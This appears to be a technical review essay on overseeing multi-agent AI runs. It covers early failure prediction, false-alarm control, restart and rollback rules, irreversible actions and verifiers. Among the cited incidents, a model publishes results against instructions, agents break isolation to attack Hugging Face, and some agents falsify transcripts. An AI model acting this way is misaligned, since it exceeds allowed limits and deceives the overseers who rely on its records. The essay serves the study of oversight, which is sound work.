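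Li and colleagues checked the effect of difficulty by grouping BrowseComp questions according to how many of GLM-4.7's eight attempts succeeded. Just before the last change of direction, the AUROC of the agent's confidence was 0.49 for hard questions, 0.54 for medium ones and 0.57 for easy ones. Success rates in the three groups were 5, 50 and 91 percent. If the groups were equally common, a predictor using only a question's group would have an AUROC of about 0.88, though this figure is slightly inflated because the same attempts defined the groups. The agent's confidence was therefore a poor guide even to the difficulty of the question.

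An overseer can use a forecast of a task's difficulty to choose a stronger team or ask for more supervision before the work starts. The forecast is much less useful as an alarm, because it contains no information about how a particular run is going, and a fresh attempt would face the same difficulty.

### Run length and percentages of a run

More than a third of the runs in Ruan and colleagues' study ended within two rounds, so the first round could be half or all of a run. Li and colleagues excluded runs of fewer than 11 steps from their timing analysis, and runs on BrowseComp averaged about 32 steps. A prediction "from the first round" and one "at 50 percent" can therefore be based on similar fractions of a run but very different amounts of work.

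Percentages also depend on the run's final length, which is unknown until the run ends. Step 10 is halfway through a 20-step run but only an eighth of the way through an 80-step run. An overseer therefore can't follow a rule such as "check at 50 percent" unless every run has the same fixed length.

Plotting results this way can also make a worthless signal look perfect. For example, the only signal might be a step counter, in a set of runs where every success takes 20 steps and every failure takes 80. Halfway through each run, the counter reads 10 for successes and 40 for failures, so its AUROC is 1. At step 10, it reads 10 on every run, so its AUROC is 0.5.

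Signals that build up over time, such as the number of repeated searches or the lowest confidence so far, can also look more predictive than they are if failed runs are longer. This may have inflated the outside reader's 0.68. Stated confidence did badly despite this possible advantage when Li and colleagues plotted it by percentage of the run. A fairer test uses step numbers, as Ruan and colleagues did, and includes only the runs still in progress at that step. Lead time can still be fairly reported as a share of the finished run, as long as the decision to raise the alarm used only the prefix.

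The two results can therefore both be right. They differ in signal, difficulty, run length and agent size, and no experiment varied these one at a time. For long research tasks, where agents keep changing direction, it seems safer to expect the weak early results, because the strong results from the first round come from models with at most 7 billion parameters on short tasks.

### Comparing runs of the same task

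*Divergent Paths* removes the effect of task difficulty by comparing a run only with other runs of the same task. The model converts each action and its result into a list of numbers representing their meaning, then combines these lists into one for the whole run. It averages the lists for several runs labelled successful and, separately, for several labelled failed. It predicts that a new run will have the same outcome as the group whose average is closer.

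With four labelled runs of each kind, the AUROC for complete runs was 0.92 on customer service, 0.88 on sequences of function calls and 0.78 on simulated medical consultations. These tasks were new to the model, and each had both successful and failed runs. Runs of the same task therefore differ in ways that reveal the outcome, at least once they are finished.

The version for unfinished runs abstains until its estimate passes a confidence threshold. At a 90 percent threshold, it made early predictions for 45 percent of the customer-service runs, and 84 percent of those predictions were correct. On function calls, it made early predictions for 37 percent, and 90 percent were correct. Lowering the threshold to 80 percent roughly doubled the number of agent steps saved, but accuracy fell to 74 and 77 percent. These estimates are somewhat too confident, because a calibrated model that waits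 until it is at least 80 percent confident would be right at least 80 percent of the time, however often it had checked. The accuracy figures combine predicted successes and failures, so they don't give a false-alarm rate.

Early predictions on the medical consultations were close to chance, partly because the outcome was still unsettled when the interview ended. When the researchers repeated only the final diagnosis ten times from the same record, between 17 and 34 percent of records, depending on the agent, produced a real mixture of right and wrong diagnoses. A predictor that knew each record's exact chance of success would still have an AUROC of 0.89 to 0.95, so this uncertainty explains some of the shortfall but not most of it.

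An overseer could use this method for work that a team repeats many times, such as a monthly report, but would need labelled attempts at each task. The model also has to be trained on similar work first. On a benchmark missing from its training data, the trained model did no better than the same network with random weights, and usually did worse.

### Alarms trained on final outcomes

PrefixGuard comes closest to a practical alarm, because Huang and colleagues set a threshold in advance and counted the runs that set off the alarm. They collected runs by 17 agent programs built on 39 models. For each step, PrefixGuard extracts fields such as the action, the tool and the result, counts their words and phrases, and feeds the counts into a recurrent network, which keeps a running summary of earlier steps.

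The network learns to predict failure within a chosen horizon H. With H = 3, a prefix counts as positive only if the run fails and at most three steps remain. With an unlimited horizon, every prefix of a failed run is positive. The results below use the unlimited horizon and allow false alarms on at most 10 percent of successful runs. The lead is an average over all failed runs, counting those without an alarm as zero.

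| Benchmark | Failed runs with an alarm | Successful runs with an alarm | Average lead, as a share of the run |
|---|---|---|---|
| WebArena (websites) | 66% | 9% | 40% |
| τ²-Bench (customer service) | 88% | 11% | 55% |
| SkillsBench (varied tasks) | 70% | 10% | 56% |
| TerminalBench (command line) | 88% | 11% | 62% |

With a three-step horizon on τ²-Bench, the alarm caught nearly every failure, but its average lead fell from 55 to 17 percent. On some benchmarks, choosing a horizon therefore means choosing between more warning time and more failures caught.

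These are the best early-warning results here, but Huang and colleagues tested only on tasks that also appeared in the training data. TerminalBench has 89 tasks and about 24,000 training runs, or roughly 270 per task, so the network could learn which tasks usually fail and recognise them by their vocabulary. It could also learn to recognise the agents that fail more often.

A simpler network that averaged the word counts of all steps so far, and so ignored their order, did as well as PrefixGuard or slightly better at the unlimited horizon on three benchmarks, and only slightly worse on WebArena. This strengthens the suspicion that the predictor mostly recognises tasks and agents, though the words in later steps can also reveal that a run is going badly. Huang and colleagues acknowledge that they have not measured performance on new tasks and agents.

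They also asked DeepSeek-V4-Pro, without any training, whether a run would fail within three steps. On SkillsBench, its ranking was no better than random. The question was unusually hard because the judge had to predict both the failure and when the run would end. The sample of 200 prefixes also probably contained fewer than 20 positive cases. The result is therefore weak evidence of how well a judge would predict whether a run fails at any later point.

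### How false alarms accumulate

A false-alarm rate per check can look harmless and still make a monitor unusable. If each check has a 2 percent chance of a false alarm and the checks are independent, the chance of at least one false alarm in n checks on a good run is

1 − 0.98ⁿ.

If each check independently has a 2 percent chance of raising a false alarm on a good run, 55 percent of good runs get at least one false alarm over 40 checks. With five agents taking 40 steps each and a check at every step, there are 200 checks, and the share rises to 98 percent. To keep it at 5 percent over 40 checks, the false alarm rate per check would have to be about 0.13 percent.

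In practice, checks are not independent, because each one covers mostly the same record as the one before. If each of 40 checks gives a false alarm on 2 percent of runs, the share of runs with at least one false alarm could be anywhere from 2 percent, if the false alarms all fall on the same runs, to 80 percent, if no two fall on the same run. An overseer therefore has to measure false alarms over whole runs, since the rate per run can't be worked out from the rate per check alone.

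PrefixGuard limits false alarms by basing its alarm threshold on the highest risk score in each successful run. On τ²-Bench, Huang and colleagues set aside 718 successful runs for calibration and sorted their highest scores from lowest to highest. They placed the threshold just above the 648th, so 70 of the 718 runs, or just under 10 percent, would have set off an alarm at some point. If future successful runs come from the same population, the chance of a false alarm on one of them is at most 10 percent, averaged over the possible calibration sets.

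With a particular calibration set, the false-alarm rate can still exceed the intended limit by chance. On the τ²-Bench test runs, the average false-alarm rate was above 10 percent at all six horizons and reached 13.1 percent at one. All six results rely on the same calibration and test runs, so they are not independent evidence of a problem.

Ruan and colleagues limit total false alarms differently. They place a check after each of the first six rounds, each with its own threshold, and search 46,656 combinations of strictness for the one that saves the most tokens while keeping a target share of the successful runs. In the crafting game, saving 60 percent of the tokens meant accepting the loss of up to one in ten successful runs. With so many combinations, it is easy to pick one that met the target only by chance. In the crafting game with Qwen-2.5-7B, the chosen combination missed its target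 in up to 12 of 20 random splits of the data. When the search had to exceed the target by two percentage points, this fell to at most 4 of 20.

Setting a reliable limit on false alarms requires new data that was not used in the search. If a monitor let through only 99 percent of successful runs, the chance that it would let through n of them in a row would be 0.99ⁿ, which falls below 5 percent at n = 299. An overseer who wants 95 percent confidence that the monitor stops no more than 1 percent of successful runs therefore needs 299 successful runs with no false alarms. If the agents succeed 30 percent of the time, collecting these takes about 1,000 runs.

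### What share of alarms is right?

Even a low false-alarm rate per run can produce many wrong alarms when most runs succeed. If 100 of 1,000 runs would fail, a monitor that detects 80 percent of failures and gives false alarms on 5 percent of good runs would raise 80 correct alarms and 45 false ones.

| | Alarm | No alarm | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Would fail | 80 | 20 | 100 |
| Would succeed | 45 | 855 | 900 |
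| Total | 125 | 875 | 1,000 |

Suppose 100 of 1,000 runs would fail, and a monitor flags 80 of them along with 5 percent of the good runs. It raises 125 alarms, of which 64 percent are right. If only 10 of the 1,000 runs would fail, the same monitor would raise about 8 correct alarms and 50 false ones, so only 14 percent would be right. If the 5 percent false alarm rate applied to each of 40 independent checks, 87 percent of good runs would get an alarm. With 100 failures, about one alarm in nine would then be right, even if the monitor caught every failure.

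A high failure rate, by contrast, can make a poor monitor look acceptable. In Li and colleagues' study, 62 percent of runs failed. Raising an alarm whenever confidence was below 90 percent halfway through a run caught 96 percent of failures. Of these alarms, 64 percent were right, compared with the 62 percent that would have been right if every run had triggered one. These averages imply that the rule also flagged roughly 88 percent of the successful runs.

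### E-valuator: a threshold that allows constant checking

E-valuator, a method by Sadhuka and colleagues, converts an existing verifier's scores into an alarm that an overseer can check after every step. It treats monitoring as a sequential hypothesis test, with the starting assumption that the run will succeed. The alarm goes off when the scores so far fit failed runs much better than successful ones.

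Let g(s₁, …, sₜ) be the probability of seeing the first t scores on a successful run, and f(s₁, …, sₜ) the probability of seeing them on a failed run. The test tracks the ratio

Mₜ = f(s₁, …, sₜ) / g(s₁, …, sₜ).

The overseer raises an alarm as soon as Mₜ reaches 1/α, so that at most a share α of successful runs trigger a false alarm. For α = 5 percent, the threshold is 20.

For example, suppose a verifier labels each step "good" or "doubtful". Suppose also that it labels 20 percent of steps doubtful in successful runs and 50 percent in failed runs, and that its labels for different steps are independent. Each doubtful step then multiplies M by 0.5/0.2 = 2.5, and each good step multiplies it by 0.5/0.8 = 0.625.

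| Step | Verdict | M after the step |
|---|---|---|
| Start | – | 1 |
| 1 | Doubtful | 2.5 |
| 2 | Doubtful | 6.25 |
| 3 | Good | 3.9 |
| 4 | Doubtful | 9.8 |
| 5 | Doubtful | 24.4 |

The alarm sounds at step 5. The good step pulled M down, so the evidence can also move in the run's favour.

On a successful run, the average multiplier is 0.2 × 2.5 + 0.8 × 0.625 = 1, so M behaves like a gambler's money in a fair game. A gambler who starts with €1, cannot go into debt and leaves on reaching €20 still has €1 on average. If more than 5 percent of such gamblers reached €20, the average would be more than €1. Therefore at most 5 percent can ever reach it, however long they play. The general form of this argument is Ville's inequality:

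P(Mₜ ≥ 1/α at some step t, given that the run succeeds) ≤ α.

The bound covers the whole run, so it is the same for 200 checks as for 40. It also holds if the overseer uses the scores so far to decide when to stop checking.

In practice nobody knows f and g, and they have to be estimated from labelled runs. One way is to train a classifier that predicts from the first t scores whether a run will fail. By Bayes' rule,

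Mₜ = [P(fail | s₁, …, sₜ) / P(succeed | s₁, …, sₜ)] × [P(succeed) / P(fail)].

If 10 percent of runs fail and the classifier gives this run a 70 percent chance of failure, M is (0.7/0.3) × (0.9/0.1) = 21, which is just enough for an alarm at the 5 percent level. If the classifier's probabilities are wrong, M is no longer a martingale, and the bound on false alarms may not hold exactly. Setting the threshold using the highest value of M in a separate set of successful runs, as PrefixGuard does with its own scores, protects against this.

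Sadhuka and colleagues tested E-valuator on six datasets with three agents. They report that it controlled false alarms better and detected more failures than the other rules they tried.

### When the guarantee breaks

The guarantee holds only if scores on future successful runs resemble those on the successful runs in the calibration data. A new model in one agent can change the scores even if it makes the agents better. Suppose the new model explains less of its reasoning, so the verifier marks 35 percent of steps in successful runs as doubtful instead of 20 percent. The average multiplier then rises from 1 to 1.28, so the 5 percent bound no longer applies. After ten steps, the average value of M on successful runs is about 12.

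A new version of the verifier or a different mix of tasks can have the same effect. In a team of agents, so can an extra reviewer, a longer budget or a new way of merging parallel logs into the sequence that the verifier scores. For an adaptive system, the calibration runs have to cover the arrangements it will use. Acting on alarms can also change the data, because a run that someone stops never shows whether it would have succeeded. An overseer who wants to recalibrate should let a random sample of flagged runs continue, if this is safe.

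If only the failure rate changes, the bound still holds because it applies only to successful runs, but the share of alarms that are correct changes.

Even when the guarantee holds, it limits only the average false-alarm rate across successful runs. If 80 percent of successful runs come from easy tasks with a 1 percent false-alarm rate and 20 percent come from hard tasks with a 21 percent rate, the overall rate is 5 percent. Most false alarms then interrupt successful runs on hard tasks, where success is rarest and often most valuable. A predictor that mainly detects task difficulty is likely to produce this pattern, so an overseer should also measure the false-alarm rate for each kind of task.

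Controlling false alarms does not make a weak verifier informative. If its scores look the same on good and bad runs, M stays at 1 and the alarm never sounds, which satisfies the false-alarm guarantee. An alarm that sounds on a random 5 percent of runs also satisfies it. In the example with 1,000 runs, this random alarm would catch 5 of the 100 failures and interrupt 45 good runs. Only 10 percent of its alarms would be right, the same as the failure rate.

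Monitors also stay silent in practice. Huang and colleagues trained 48 simplified monitors, each of which could assign only a limited number of risk levels, and set their thresholds for a 10 percent false-alarm budget. Twenty-five of them raised no alarm on any test run.

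## Acting on an uncertain verdict while the system runs

Suppose an alarm goes off at step four of the solar run, after the writer has named the wrong country. The overseer knows only that the run looks more like past failures than past successes. Whether to wait for the reviewer depends on how likely the run is to be repaired, what restarting it would achieve, and what the agents could do in the meantime.

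| Response | When it makes sense | Cost if it is the wrong choice |
|---|---|---|
| Continue | A later agent will probably repair the error, and nothing harmful can happen first | The team wastes its remaining budget, builds on the error or does harm |
| Gather more evidence | A cheap check could change the decision | Time and money, often spent confirming correct work |
| Ask a person | The possible loss is large, or the decision depends on facts outside the record | The run waits, and the reviewer has less time for other cases |
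| Return to a saved state | The error is recent and the earlier work is sound | Good work disappears, or the error lies further back and returns |
| Restart | A fresh run has a better chance within the remaining budget | A run that would have succeeded is lost, and its replacement may fail |
| Stop | Further work is hopeless or too dangerous | A success is lost, and a task may remain half done |

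### When intervening makes things worse

An accurate forecast of failure doesn't guarantee a useful intervention. In *The Intervention Paradox*, Vasudev, Russak and colleagues (2026) trained a small critic to predict whether single agents would fail, which reached an AUROC of 0.94 on tasks it had not seen. When the critic predicted failure, the system either undid the agent's last action and let it retry, or kept the action and added a warning. On HotpotQA questions, an agent based on MiniMax-M2.1 succeeded 64 percent of the time without the critic and at most 38.5 percent with it. The success rate of another agent, based on GLM-4.7, fell by between 0 and 4 percentage points.

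Let p be the share of tasks that fail without intervention, r the share of those failures that intervention turns into successes, and d the share of successes that it turns into failures. The success rate then changes by

pr − (1 − p)d,

which is positive only if p > d/(r + d). In a pilot on simulated household tasks, r was about 12 percent and d about 56 percent, so intervention would pay only if the agent failed more than 82 percent of the time. It failed 89 percent of the time, which gives an expected gain of 4 to 5 points. On the full set of 202 tasks, the best gain was 2.8 points.

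Some of the measured disruption is probably due to chance, because an agent that solves a hard task once may fail the next time even without interference. A second set of runs without the critic would show how much. Vasudev and colleagues sensibly recommend a pilot of 50 tasks before switching interventions on. But when the agent fails 89 percent of the time, 50 tasks include only five or six successes for estimating d.

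Asking the agent to check its work is a milder response, but it can also be wasteful. In *Good Judgment, Bad Advice*, Vats (2026) had a cheap decision model called Jev supervise a single Claude Sonnet 5.5 agent on 21 command-line tasks. At fixed moments, Jev told the agent to continue, investigate, recover or abandon the run. When the agent said it had finished, Jev either accepted this or asked it to verify the work. A placebo intervened at the same moments but picked its responses at random, in the proportions Jev had used in earlier trials.

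The agent passed 73.0 percent of its attempts both with the Jev controller and with no controller, but Jev raised the cost per attempt by 19 percent. With the placebo, the agent passed 71.4 percent at about the same cost as with no controller. The test was too small to rule out a 10-point difference in pass rate, but the extra cost was consistent across most tasks.

Most of the checks were of correct work. When Vats replayed the unsupervised agent's finish requests to Jev, 87 percent came from runs that passed, as did 79 percent of the requests that Jev rated doubtful. No controller abandoned a run, even though all 15 attempts at one task failed after reaching a time or cost limit. Jev could rank finished runs reasonably well (AUROC 0.78), but its rule for turning scores into actions did not account for how often the agent was right.

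### When to restart

Shen and colleagues define R(x, b) as the probability that a fresh run of task x succeeds within b steps. An overseer can estimate it from earlier runs of the same task by counting how many succeeded within that limit. If the current run has used t of its B steps, the rule is to restart when

R(x, B − t) − V(hₜ) ≥ μ.

V(hₜ) is the prefix value, and μ is a margin that allows for the trouble of restarting and for estimation errors. Both terms use the remaining steps, because restarting doesn't recover the steps already taken.

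Suppose a team has 100 steps to repair a software bug. In 20 earlier runs of this task, the team succeeded within 30 steps twice, within 60 steps nine times and within 100 steps twelve times. At step 40 of a new run, the prefix value is 0.25. A fresh run would have the remaining 60 steps, so R is 9/20, or 0.45. Restarting gains 0.20, which is more than a margin of 0.10.

If the overseer waits until step 70, the prefix value may have fallen to 0.10, but a fresh run would then have only 30 steps and R would also be 0.10. A restart would no longer help, even though the run looks worse than before.

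An R of 0.45 estimated from 20 earlier runs has a standard error of about 0.11, before counting any error in V. An overseer who has only an alarm can replace V with the share of flagged runs that would have succeeded. In the earlier example, this was 45 of 125, or 36 percent, so a fresh success rate of 0.45 would fall just short of the margin. R also has to be the success rate on this task, not the average task, since alarms may cluster on hard tasks where a fresh run would be likely to fail too. Shen and colleagues' restarts did beat continuing, but only at points chosen from hundreds of continuations.

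Returning to a saved state follows the same logic. If the team would succeed in half of its attempts from the state saved at step 20, with 60 steps left, returning there is better than starting fresh, at 0.45, or continuing the current run, at 0.25. However, the agents may repeat their mistake if they return with only the information they had before. *Rollback the World, Keep the Reflection* (2026) therefore lets an agent ask to return to an earlier state and bring back a lesson about what went wrong.

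Some tasks give a score instead of a pass or fail, and the best of several attempts counts. For these, *GainCtrl* (2026) predicts at each checkpoint how much continuing could add to a reference score. When the predicted gain is below a calibrated threshold, it ends the attempt and starts another if any remain. The aim is to save tokens without lowering the final score by more than a set amount.

For a team, the saved state has to cover every agent, as it does in the repairs by Lu and Zhang. Even a complete restoration covers only the system itself. *Revisable by Design* (2026) points out that one can always cut back an agent's context, but the outside world returns to its earlier state only if the agent's actions were reversible. If the first run has already booked a flight, a fresh run may succeed less often than R suggests.

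### Detection and repair in one experiment

*Real-Time Detection and Repair of LLM Agent Failures* (Dubey, 2026) tested the whole sequence from alarm to repair, mostly with small models that worked alone and used tools. One detector learned from successful runs how steps normally look, including their wording, the model's uncertainty and its tool use, and raised an alarm when a run kept departing from that pattern. The other detector was a set of programmed checks. One check recomputed the agent's reported total from the tool results, and another confirmed that the agent had made every required call.

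| Detector | Failed runs caught | False alarms on successful runs |
|---|---|---|
| Learned monitor | 54% | 11 of 63 |
| Recomputed total | 60% | 0 of 63 |
| Recomputed total and required calls | 96% | 0 of 63 |

Dubey wrote the checks after examining failures in these runs, so the figures overstate how well the checks work. On 120 new runs, the unchanged checks caught 93 percent of failures and raised no false alarms on 64 successes. Zero out of 64 is still compatible with a true false-alarm rate of up to about 4.6 percent.

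To repair 55 flagged failures, the system returned each run to the last step at which the agent had gathered facts, then reran the agent from there with different instructions. None of the 55 runs would have succeeded if left alone. Each figure is an average over three repeats.

| What the agent received after the rollback | Failed runs recovered |
|---|---|
| Nothing new | 16% |
| An instruction to check again | 36% |
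| The name of the failed check | 45% |
| The finding, with the values | 36% |
| An instruction to use the calculator | 28% |

Telling the agent which check had failed raised success across all 120 runs from 52 to 73 percent and took about one extra model call per run. Sampling again after each alarm without that information would have recovered about 9 runs, or 7 of the 21 percentage points. The other 14 points came from what the agent learned about the failure. The detector identified the failed check, and because it raised no false alarms, the repairs broke no correct runs.

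The comparison had no condition in which every run, flagged or not, was instructed to check again, so it is unclear how much of the gain requires a detector. Naming the check still works better than plain resampling after correction for the five instructions tested, but only slightly better than a general instruction. Judging by the counts, these also appear to be the runs from which Dubey developed the checks, so the gain on new runs may be slightly smaller.

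The results apply to work with totals and required calls that a program can inspect. The program can recompute a total only after the agent has produced an answer, but this is still before anyone acts on it. In live tests with broken tools, retrying returned the same broken result. Stopping helped when agents were stuck in a loop, ending those runs after 10 steps instead of 30.

### A separate rule for harm

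The restart rule concerns only success, and agents often break rules in runs that succeed, as Cao and colleagues found. An overseer therefore also has to estimate the probability q that the next action causes harm, the loss L if it does, and the cost c of a delay. The basic rule is to pause when

qL > c.

Suppose a team is about to email a report to 3,000 customers. The prefix value is 0.95, but there is a 2 percent chance that the attachment contains private data, which would cost the company €50,000. The expected loss is €1,000. If a human review would cost €40 in time and delay, the overseer should pause the run for it. Even a reviewer who would notice only 80 percent of such mistakes would prevent an expected loss of €800.

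If nobody is available to review the email, the overseer must either let it be sent or stop the run. If success is worth €500, continuing has an expected benefit of 0.95 × €500 = €475 and an expected loss of €1,000, so the overseer should stop the run even though it is 95 percent likely to succeed.

q is hard to estimate. With a reviewer who catches 80 percent of mistakes, review is worth its cost whenever q is above 40/(0.8 × 50,000), or 0.1 percent. A verifier that decided alone which emails to let through would have to distinguish risks of one in a thousand from risks of one in ten thousand, and none of the verifiers discussed so far has shown that accuracy. Requiring review for certain kinds of action, such as sending customer data outside the company, is safer. Those reviews happen whatever the verifier's score, and a worrying score can pause other actions too.

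Pausing has risks too. Agents paused halfway through moving a database may leave it unusable, and agents paused while closing a security hole may leave it open. In such cases c is large, and the best time to pause is before the operation begins.

### Actions that nobody can undo

A warning after an irreversible action can limit further damage, but only a check before execution can prevent the action. Waghmare and Sufi (2026), in *Can You Undo It?*, set three conditions for exact restoration:

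- a complete record of the earlier state exists;
- the agent, or whoever is acting through it, can already write that state back without another person's help;
- no outsider has seen, received or acted on the changed state.

An email to customers fails the third condition as soon as someone receives it, however good the backups are.

Restoring a private file can also cause damage. In tests by Waghmare and Sufi, putting back a saved copy recovered the original text but erased changes another writer had made after the agent's edit. Merging the versions kept the later changes when the edits were in separate paragraphs, but left overlapping edits unresolved. In a multi-agent system the other writer may be another agent, so an overseer should check for later changes before restoring anything.

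Software can screen for irreversible actions in advance. *POLAR* (2026) looks for later calls that could reverse or compensate for a planned one. It scores the planned call highest if it can be fully reversed, lower if it can only be compensated for, depending on the damage that remains, and zero if it has an external side effect. Waghmare and Sufi's system instead assigns each tool call to one of five classes and asks a person about calls in the three strictest. Unrecognised calls go into the strictest class.

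The researchers replayed 2,158 recorded runs by single agents to see where this policy would have asked for approval. Some runs included attempts to manipulate the agent. In 29 of the runs where manipulation succeeded, the researchers could link the harm to a particular action, and the policy would have asked about all 29. A simpler policy that only distinguished reading from writing would have asked about 18. The other 11 were covered only because the full policy treats web visits as a way to disclose information. Because nobody reran the agents, the replay does not show how many attacks the approvals would have prevented.

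Deciding what counts as reversible also takes judgment. One of the two researchers reviewed the classes of 148 tools, mostly by approving an AI system's suggestions, and agreed with the existing class for 75. He chose a stricter class for 67 of the other 73.

### Other agents may carry on

If the overseer stops only the searcher in the solar run, the writer still has the faulty table and can finish the report. To contain the error, the overseer has to find all the agents that received the table, directly or indirectly, and hold their outgoing work. The overseer can use the "happened before" relation to identify which events could have depended on the table. When the logs are too incomplete to trace these links, pausing the whole team is safer, although this also interrupts agents whose work is sound. Programs and scheduled jobs that an agent has started can keep running after the agent stops,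 so the overseer has to deal with them separately.

Once an output leaves the system, stopping every agent may not be enough. OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) describes a model that published a research result on a public site, against its instructions. OpenAI withdrew the publication quickly, but other participants in the same competition had already used the method. One of the later entries came from an agent based on another company's model.

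### Two cases from 2026

In July 2026, agents in an OpenAI cybersecurity test attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. OpenAI had meant to isolate the agents from each other, but about 1,200 of them exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files, and about 700 joined the attack. *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) describes an investigation by two staff members of METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, and the chief scientist of Redwood Research, which studies AI safety.

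To understand the incident, the investigators had to consider the agents together. Some agents risked failing their own tasks to gather information for the group, so a forecast of each agent's success would not have shown why they did this. The investigators traced messages to the agents that wrote and read them and reconstructed missing times. They had about 1,300 transcripts, many of them millions of tokens long, and used about $400,000 in API credits in six days. AI agents did much of the reading and made errors that the investigators did not notice for some time. At least 7 percent of the transcripts contained passages that the agents under investigation had falsified, in what seem to have been small tests.

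In the other case, OpenAI found that a long-running model could take a series of steps that each looked acceptable but together led to an outcome nobody would have approved. OpenAI added a monitor that reads the whole session so far, pauses it when the model seems to be breaking a restriction, and alerts the user. The user can then let the work continue if the alarm was false.

OpenAI tested the monitor and its other new safeguards by replaying a small number of situations in which the model had misbehaved. The safeguards caught considerably more of the unwanted actions than before, and OpenAI judged the rest to be low in severity. However, the model did not always behave the same way in the replays, and OpenAI gives no detection or false-alarm rates.

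Neither case measures how reliable a verifier is on unfinished runs. Wijk and colleagues started from an attack they already knew had happened, and they did not set out to assess how well OpenAI's safeguards worked. The cases show that an overseer sometimes needs to connect activity across many agents or many steps, but not how often an existing verifier would do so in time.

### What a verifier can decide alone

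Current evidence supports letting a verifier act alone when its mistakes do little harm and someone has measured the effect of its interventions. It can return work that fails a programmed check if the check has been tested on new runs. It can restart a run or return it to a saved state if the agents have changed nothing outside the system and a pilot with the same team showed a net gain. It can also pause an agent before a listed irreversible action, since a mistaken pause usually causes only a delay.

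A person should decide whether an irreversible action goes ahead, whether agents resume after an alarm about harm, and whether to reverse changes that others may have built on. A person should also decide whether to end a valuable run permanently, unless the team has reached a fixed limit on time or cost. These decisions depend on losses and circumstances that may not be in the record, and no study discussed here shows a verifier making them reliably.

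The resulting workload can be large. In the replay by Waghmare and Sufi, 1,209 runs without an attack led to 1,904 approval requests, about 1.57 per run. Those runs averaged only about seven agent calls, so a team working for hundreds of steps might make far more requests. Saving copies of files beforehand eliminated just one request.

At the same rate, 1,000 runs a day would produce about 1,570 requests. If each takes two minutes to review, that is 52 hours of work. The monitor in the earlier example would add 125 alarms, which would take another 42 hours at 20 minutes each. Handling both would require about 12 people working eight-hour days. These review times are assumptions, but even if reviewers worked twice as fast, the company would need six people.

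People already seem to supervise less closely when tasks are complex. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) analysed millions of interactions with agents. According to The Decoder's news report on the study, *AI agents are thriving in software development but barely exist anywhere else*, some form of human oversight covered 87 percent of tool calls on simple tasks and 67 percent on complex ones. Experienced users of Anthropic's coding agent approved fewer steps in advance but interrupted about 9 percent of steps, compared with 5 percent for new users. Interrupting an agent mid-run can work for someone following one agent, but nobody can follow 1,000 runs that way.

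A company can reduce the queue by giving agents fewer permissions, approving some destinations in advance, or grouping similar requests. If the queue is still too long, the company should run fewer agents. Raising the alarm threshold until staff can handle the queue would leave some runs unreviewed without anyone having decided that their risks were acceptable.

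## Verifiers that gather evidence and systems built to be checked

An overseer who doubts the searcher's capacity table can open the web page and read the column heading, but a verifier that sees only the record can't. If nobody saved the page, the verifier can't tell from the record what the table contains. One remedy is to let the verifier investigate, and another is to require agents to submit their evidence with their results. Most tests of both ideas involve agents that work alone, and most begin after the run has ended.

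### Letting the verifier look for itself

*Agentic Reward Modeling* (Cui, Huang and colleagues, 2026) describes an agent that had to turn on Ubuntu's Do Not Disturb mode. The agent clicked the switch and reported success, but the menu had closed before a screenshot could capture the result, so the record did not show whether the click had worked. The paper's verifier, VAGEN, opened the menu, saw that the switch was still off, and confirmed this with shell commands.

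VAGEN starts once the agent has finished. A language model first condenses the record to what the agent saw and did at each step, leaving out its plans, which may contain mistakes. VAGEN then goes through three stages and stops as soon as it has enough evidence:

1. Judge from the condensed record and the last screenshot.
2. Look at earlier screenshots that seem relevant.
3. Inspect the computer with shell commands, Python code, or the mouse and keyboard.

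It always answers success or failure, with low, medium or high confidence.

The main test used 361 desktop tasks. One agent completed them 56 percent of the time and a weaker one 22 percent. VAGEN agreed with human labels on 92.9 percent of the stronger agent's runs and 93.4 percent of the weaker agent's. A judge based on the same model, which read all the actions and the last 15 screenshots, agreed with them on 84.7 and 85.3 percent.

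VAGEN's accuracy was only 83.1 and 85.0 percent when measured against the benchmark's own test scripts. Two annotators had reread the runs that the scripts marked as failures and agreed that 34 of those by the stronger agent were successes. The change in accuracy suggests that VAGEN had accepted nearly all of those 34. The relabelling is reasonable because the scripts do reject valid work, such as a correctly identified photo with an unexpected file name. But people and language models may also share a tendency to accept work that looks right.

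Without the tools for inspecting the computer, accuracy against the scripts fell to 78.5 and 79.2 percent. But VAGEN needed many steps to inspect a run, averaging 17.4 for the stronger agent's runs, which themselves averaged 28.5. Cui and colleagues argue that checking a task is easier than doing it because VAGEN was right 83 percent of the time while the agent succeeded 56 percent of the time. Those figures aren't comparable, since a verifier that accepted every run would be right 56 percent of the time.

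### A verifier that can decline to answer

*VeriCUA* (Sun, Yu and colleagues, 2026) presents a verifier that may abstain. This verifier also starts after the run ends. It first finds out which applications, folders and databases exist, then writes a list of requirements. It chooses checks for each requirement and marks the requirement as met, unmet or unknown.

The agent's statement that it has finished can suggest where to look, but only direct evidence, such as the contents of a saved file, can establish that a requirement is met. When VeriCUA has access to the machine, it needs only one reading of stored data to mark a requirement as met, but two separate checks that agree to mark it as unmet. It judges the run a success if every mandatory requirement is met and a failure if any is unmet, and otherwise abstains.

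In one case, a user asked for one video and the agent recorded three clips. Two simpler verifiers accepted the run, but VeriCUA found the extra clips in the phone's media storage.

All three verifiers in the table use the same model, and the figures are percentages. The first three columns of figures give accuracy over all runs, counting VeriCUA's abstentions as "failure".

| Type of task | Judge that sees the last screenshot | Automatically written test script | VeriCUA | Runs VeriCUA decided | VeriCUA's accuracy on decided runs |
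|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Phone | 78.4 | 82.4 | 90.5 | 82 | 95.1 |
| Desktop | 73.4 | 75.9 | 79.5 | 78 | 88.7 |
| Scientific software | 71.6 | 76.9 | 86.4 | 70 | 91.6 |

Counting abstentions as failures inflates VeriCUA's accuracy on scientific software. The agent failed 76 percent of those runs, so a verifier that rejected everything would score 76 percent. About a quarter of the VeriCUA verdicts counted as correct there were abstentions on failed runs. The last two columns are more useful to an overseer, who has to handle undecided runs another way. At 1,000 runs a day, abstention rates of 18 to 30 percent would leave 180 to 300 runs for people or further checks.

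Access to stored data made the biggest difference to how many runs VeriCUA could decide. On the phone tasks, it decided 45 percent of runs when it could only inspect the screen, and 82 percent when it could also read files and databases. It wrongly accepted 3 of 41 failed runs in each case.

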